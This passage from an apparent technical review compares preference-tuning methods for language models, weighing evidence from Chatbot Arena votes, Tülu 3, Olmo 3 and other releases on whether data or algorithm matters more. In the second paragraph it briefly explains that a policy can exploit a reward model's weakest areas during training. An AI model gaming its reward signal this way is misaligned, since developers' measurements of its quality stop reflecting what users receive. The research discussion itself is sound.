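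The researchers then put the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena without revealing the models' names. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days in September 2024. The best copy, trained with labels from Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the site's scale, that lead means the copy would beat the starting model about 55% of the time. Only four of the nine copies were clearly better than the starting model, and four had slightly lower ratings. All nine reward models were popular or high-scoring, so running DPO with a well-regarded reward model does not ensure that users will notice an improvement.

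A reward model's accuracy on single human comparisons best predicted the users' ratings. Its accuracy in ranking the 20 models in the earlier dataset had almost no predictive value. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the users' ratings. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

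They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the users' ratings, but with only nine models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared 12 measures in 12 domains, and the best result from so many comparisons will look stronger than it is. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because the researchers chose reward models that already scored well on it, and any measure predicts less well when its scores span a narrow range.

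This experiment used a single algorithm, so it doesn't show which algorithm users prefer. Researchers could test this by keeping the labels fixed and varying the loss, but they would need many votes. If users preferred one algorithm's model 52% of the time, researchers would need about 4,900 votes on that pair of models to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. Frick and colleagues had about 190 votes per pair.

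### What the developers of Tülu 3 tried

Unlike most developers' reports, *Tulu 3* (2024) gives results for the algorithms that the team rejected. The developers trained an early instruction-tuned checkpoint on UltraFeedback with four algorithms and averaged the scores over their test suite.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
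| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, and the developers adopted it. But they tried six settings for it and only one for plain DPO. The winning run made one pass through the data. With three passes and the same β, learning rate and batch size, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4. The only run of plain DPO also made three passes, so the comparison doesn't show that dividing by length caused the improvement.

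The change also weakens the link to the theory. The term β log Z(x) cancels in DPO's derivation, but dividing each log-ratio by the response's length leaves

```
β log Z(x) × ( 1/length of y_w  −  1/length of y_l )
```

which is zero only if the responses are equally long or Z(x) is 1. The method that reached users is therefore a modification of DPO without DPO's equivalence to RLHF.

Later in development, the developers compared DPO with PPO more carefully, on the same prompts. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The developers had trained only one reward model for PPO and hadn't tuned it, and they acknowledge that more effort might have raised PPO's score. They chose DPO because it used less machine time, but kept PPO for the later stage of training,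 where a program checks the answers.

Their data experiments are also relevant to the proofs. Guarantees for DPO improve with the number of comparisons, N, and the theory treats those comparisons as independent. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and pairing them in every possible way increased the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, but performance stayed about the same. This isn't surprising, since the ratings of four responses already determine the winner of all six pairs. Adding new prompts did help, so the number of pairs can greatly overstate how much information a dataset contains.

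### Released models in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO as a way to improve reasoning as well as style. The developers applied DPO to the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, using 200,000 pairs of strong and weak responses from two Qwen 3 models, a method they call delta learning. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Instruction fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
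|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores and lowered the other six. The gains in mathematics and coding are more convincing than the gain on AlpacaEval 2 because they don't depend on a model judge.

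The developers also found that training the model further to imitate Qwen 3 32B's responses made it worse, even though the same responses were useful as the preferred responses in pairs. On this data, Liu and colleagues' imitation loss would therefore train the model to copy text that it no longer benefits from copying. It is not known whether the loss's protection against poor coverage would outweigh this harm. The developers dealt with the risk of overtraining more simply, by making one pass over the data and trying several learning rates and dataset sizes. They found that stopping early was important.

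A recipe that works for one model can fail for another. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on Olmo 3's preference data at first made the model less accurate, although the same recipe did not do this to an ordinary dense network. The developers suspected the mechanisms that keep the router from overusing some experts, because they had configured them for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched these mechanisms off during DPO, training improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning. DPO's theory does not cover routers, so a team could easily have blamed the DPO loss function for a fault elsewhere in the training setup.

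Cohere used two newer, theoretically motivated algorithms to train Command A, released in 2025. Self-improving robust preference optimisation is derived from a min–max problem whose solution is meant not to depend on which policy generated the training pairs. Contrastive policy gradient generalises IPO and can learn from responses that another policy generated. But as Lambert notes, Command A's training also involved building specialised models and merging their weights. The finished model's quality is therefore weak evidence for either algorithm.

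Preference pairs are no longer central to training in several of the best-documented models of 2026. Lambert describes a pattern that began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers fine-tune a general model, train specialist versions of it with extensive reinforcement learning, then use the specialists as teachers for a single student, which learns from their feedback on its own responses. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 used nine. Lambert expects preference tuning to move back towards reinforcement learning as well, because developers will already have the infrastructure as they do more reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, developers could use DPO less even without new evidence that its theory is wrong.

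### Whether data matter more than the algorithm

Overall, Lambert judges that the choice among direct alignment algorithms is "far less important than the initial model and the data used". In support, he cites *Tulu 3* (of which he was the first author), Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, and a paper that combines several improvements to DPO. The next table shows how much average scores changed in three studies. They used different tests, so only changes within the same study are comparable.

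| Study | What changed | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Djuhera and colleagues | Starting model: Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5 points |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Five preference datasets, all with DPO | 3.8 points (Llama), 2.5 points (Qwen) |
| Ivison and colleagues | Fourteen preference datasets, all with DPO | 9.5 points |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO or PPO | 0.7 points |
| *Tulu 3* | Fourteen mixtures of preference data | 1.7 points |
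| *Tulu 3* | Four algorithms, each at its best setting | 4.4 points |

The evidence that the starting model matters is fairly strong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Qwen the same instruction fine-tuning. Before any preference training, Qwen's lead over Llama was larger than the gain either model got from the best preference dataset. The Chatbot Arena experiment also supports this, since an unmodified Llama 3.1 70B was rated 1228, higher than all nine preference-trained 8B models.

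Ivison and colleagues provide the clearest support for the claim about data. The Interconnects post summarises part of their work as a sequence of gains on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model: 1.3 points from DPO on an older, noisier dataset, 2.9 points with UltraFeedback, and 1.2 points from a switch to PPO. The better data therefore added 1.6 points if the second gain includes the first, or 2.9 if it doesn't.

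The figures from *Tulu 3* are evidence against Lambert's judgement, but they don't refute it, because the algorithms weren't tuned equally and the 14 mixtures shared many datasets. Gorbatovski and colleagues' study gives the judgement only limited support, because it mainly compared losses, not datasets, and pairwise losses clearly beat pointwise ones at 8B.

Any such comparison also depends on which options the researchers include. Including a few bad datasets will make the choice of data look important, and testing only close variants of DPO will make algorithms look interchangeable. In Djuhera and colleagues' study, the datasets differed in size and subject as well as quality. The code dataset raised Llama's score on the HumanEval coding test from 57.9 to 70.7 but left its overall average almost unchanged, so the dataset's value depends on how much the developer cares about coding.

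How useful a dataset is also depends on the algorithm. The preference pairs that Melikidze and colleagues found best for DPO were far less useful for IPO and SimPO. Even the learning rate can reverse a comparison of datasets. When the Tülu 3 team trained its 70-billion-parameter model, the final data mixture beat another by 3.2 points at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ but lost to it by 1.6 points at 5 × 10⁻⁷. A fair test of Lambert's judgement would require training models with every algorithm on every dataset, with the same amount of tuning for each combination.

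The judgement is still reasonable advice for a developer choosing among pairwise losses for ordinary chat data. It applies less well to the choice between offline and online training, which changes the data as well as the algorithm. Lambert himself concludes that reinforcement learning gives slightly better quality than DPO, and that DPO remains popular because it is simple and lets teams test new data quickly.

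Popularity is therefore a poor measure of whether a theorem's guarantee holds in practice. A team may keep DPO because it needs little compute, because the team's software already supports it, or because earlier models used it. The Interconnects post reports that prominent practitioners considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken", which would put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage even if the method itself were good. An algorithm such as χPO or XPO may be missing from a developer's comparison because it failed in unpublished tests or because nobody tried it.

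Closed developers publish too little to settle the matter. Lambert writes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. According to Interconnects, people in the industry said privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5%" on average, but they did not say on which tests, so the claim is hard to check. Ivison and colleagues' open comparison found a much smaller lead for PPO.
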